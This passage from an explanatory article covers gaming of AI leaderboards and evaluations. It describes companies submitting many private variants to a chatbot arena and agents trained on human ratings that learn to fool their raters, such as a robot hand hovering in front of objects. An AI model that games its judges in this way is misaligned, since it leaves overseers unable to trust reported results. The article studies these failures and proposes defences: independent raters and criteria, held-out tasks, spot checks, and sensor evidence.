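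Fresh votes would not remove a second advantage, which comes from learning what the site's users ask and like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from arena requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is strong evidence that the data helps with requests of that kind, but it does not by itself show how the data affects other work. Access to the data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with openly available weights together received less than a third.

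Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and began the study after one of those models seemed to appear too rarely. They therefore have a stake in the outcome, but that is not a reason to dismiss their numbers. They recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to perhaps three variants at a time.

The same pressures could affect public rankings of agents. Atreya and colleagues warn of this for RoboArena, but think it less likely while robots' abilities are still limited. RoboArena's blind comparisons and freely chosen tasks give it some protection, but a laboratory could still submit many versions and advertise the one that happened to score highest, or train a robot to move in ways that look confident to evaluators.

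### Keeping the test separate from the training

The simplest precaution is to use different people for training and testing, so that an agent doesn't benefit in the test from having learned the habits of particular raters. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators were new to the outputs, and the trained models' outputs still misled them. New raters with the same limited view will often make the same mistakes, so the test should also use different criteria or evidence. For example, if the training rewards visible progress, the test could check whether the person who gave the instruction can use the result.

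Testing an agent on tasks held out of training shows whether it has learned more than particular answers. Such tests are less useful for detecting an agent that has learned to exploit its judges, because a trick can work on new tasks too. DeepMind found that its agent earned similar rewards on training and held-out episodes. This was evidence against memorisation, but an agent that fooled its judges by hovering its hand in front of every new object would also earn similar rewards on both.

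The held-out tasks also need to be hard enough to reveal differences between agents. DeepMind trained another version of its agent with a simulated setter in place of recorded ones. The two versions did equally well in live sessions and on an easier set of scenarios, but the version trained with the simulated setter did significantly worse on the 162 challenging scenarios.

Spot checks with fuller information address the exploitation of raters more directly. A researcher can view the robot hand from a second camera, read an object's position from the simulator, inspect the agent's files or give an expert unlimited time. Checking more examples under the usual conditions may not help because, as Wen and colleagues point out, developers are human and can be misled too.

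Such checks are most informative when done both before and after training. Suppose raters accept 60% of an agent's episodes before training and 75% afterwards. Researchers examine 100 randomly chosen accepted episodes from each stage and find 10 failures before training and 28 after. The share of all episodes that are confirmed successes is then 54% both times ($0.60\times0.90$ and $0.75\times0.72$), so the apparent gain of 15 points disappears. With samples of this size, the increase in wrongly accepted episodes is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers should also check some rejected episodes, in case raters have become stricter or more lenient about real successes.

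If the checks reveal a trick, developers will want to correct the training, as Christiano and colleagues did with their depth cues. But once the agent trains on the better view, that view is no longer an independent test. The evaluators then need evidence that has not influenced the reward, such as readings from a sensor in the object that records whether the hand has lifted it.
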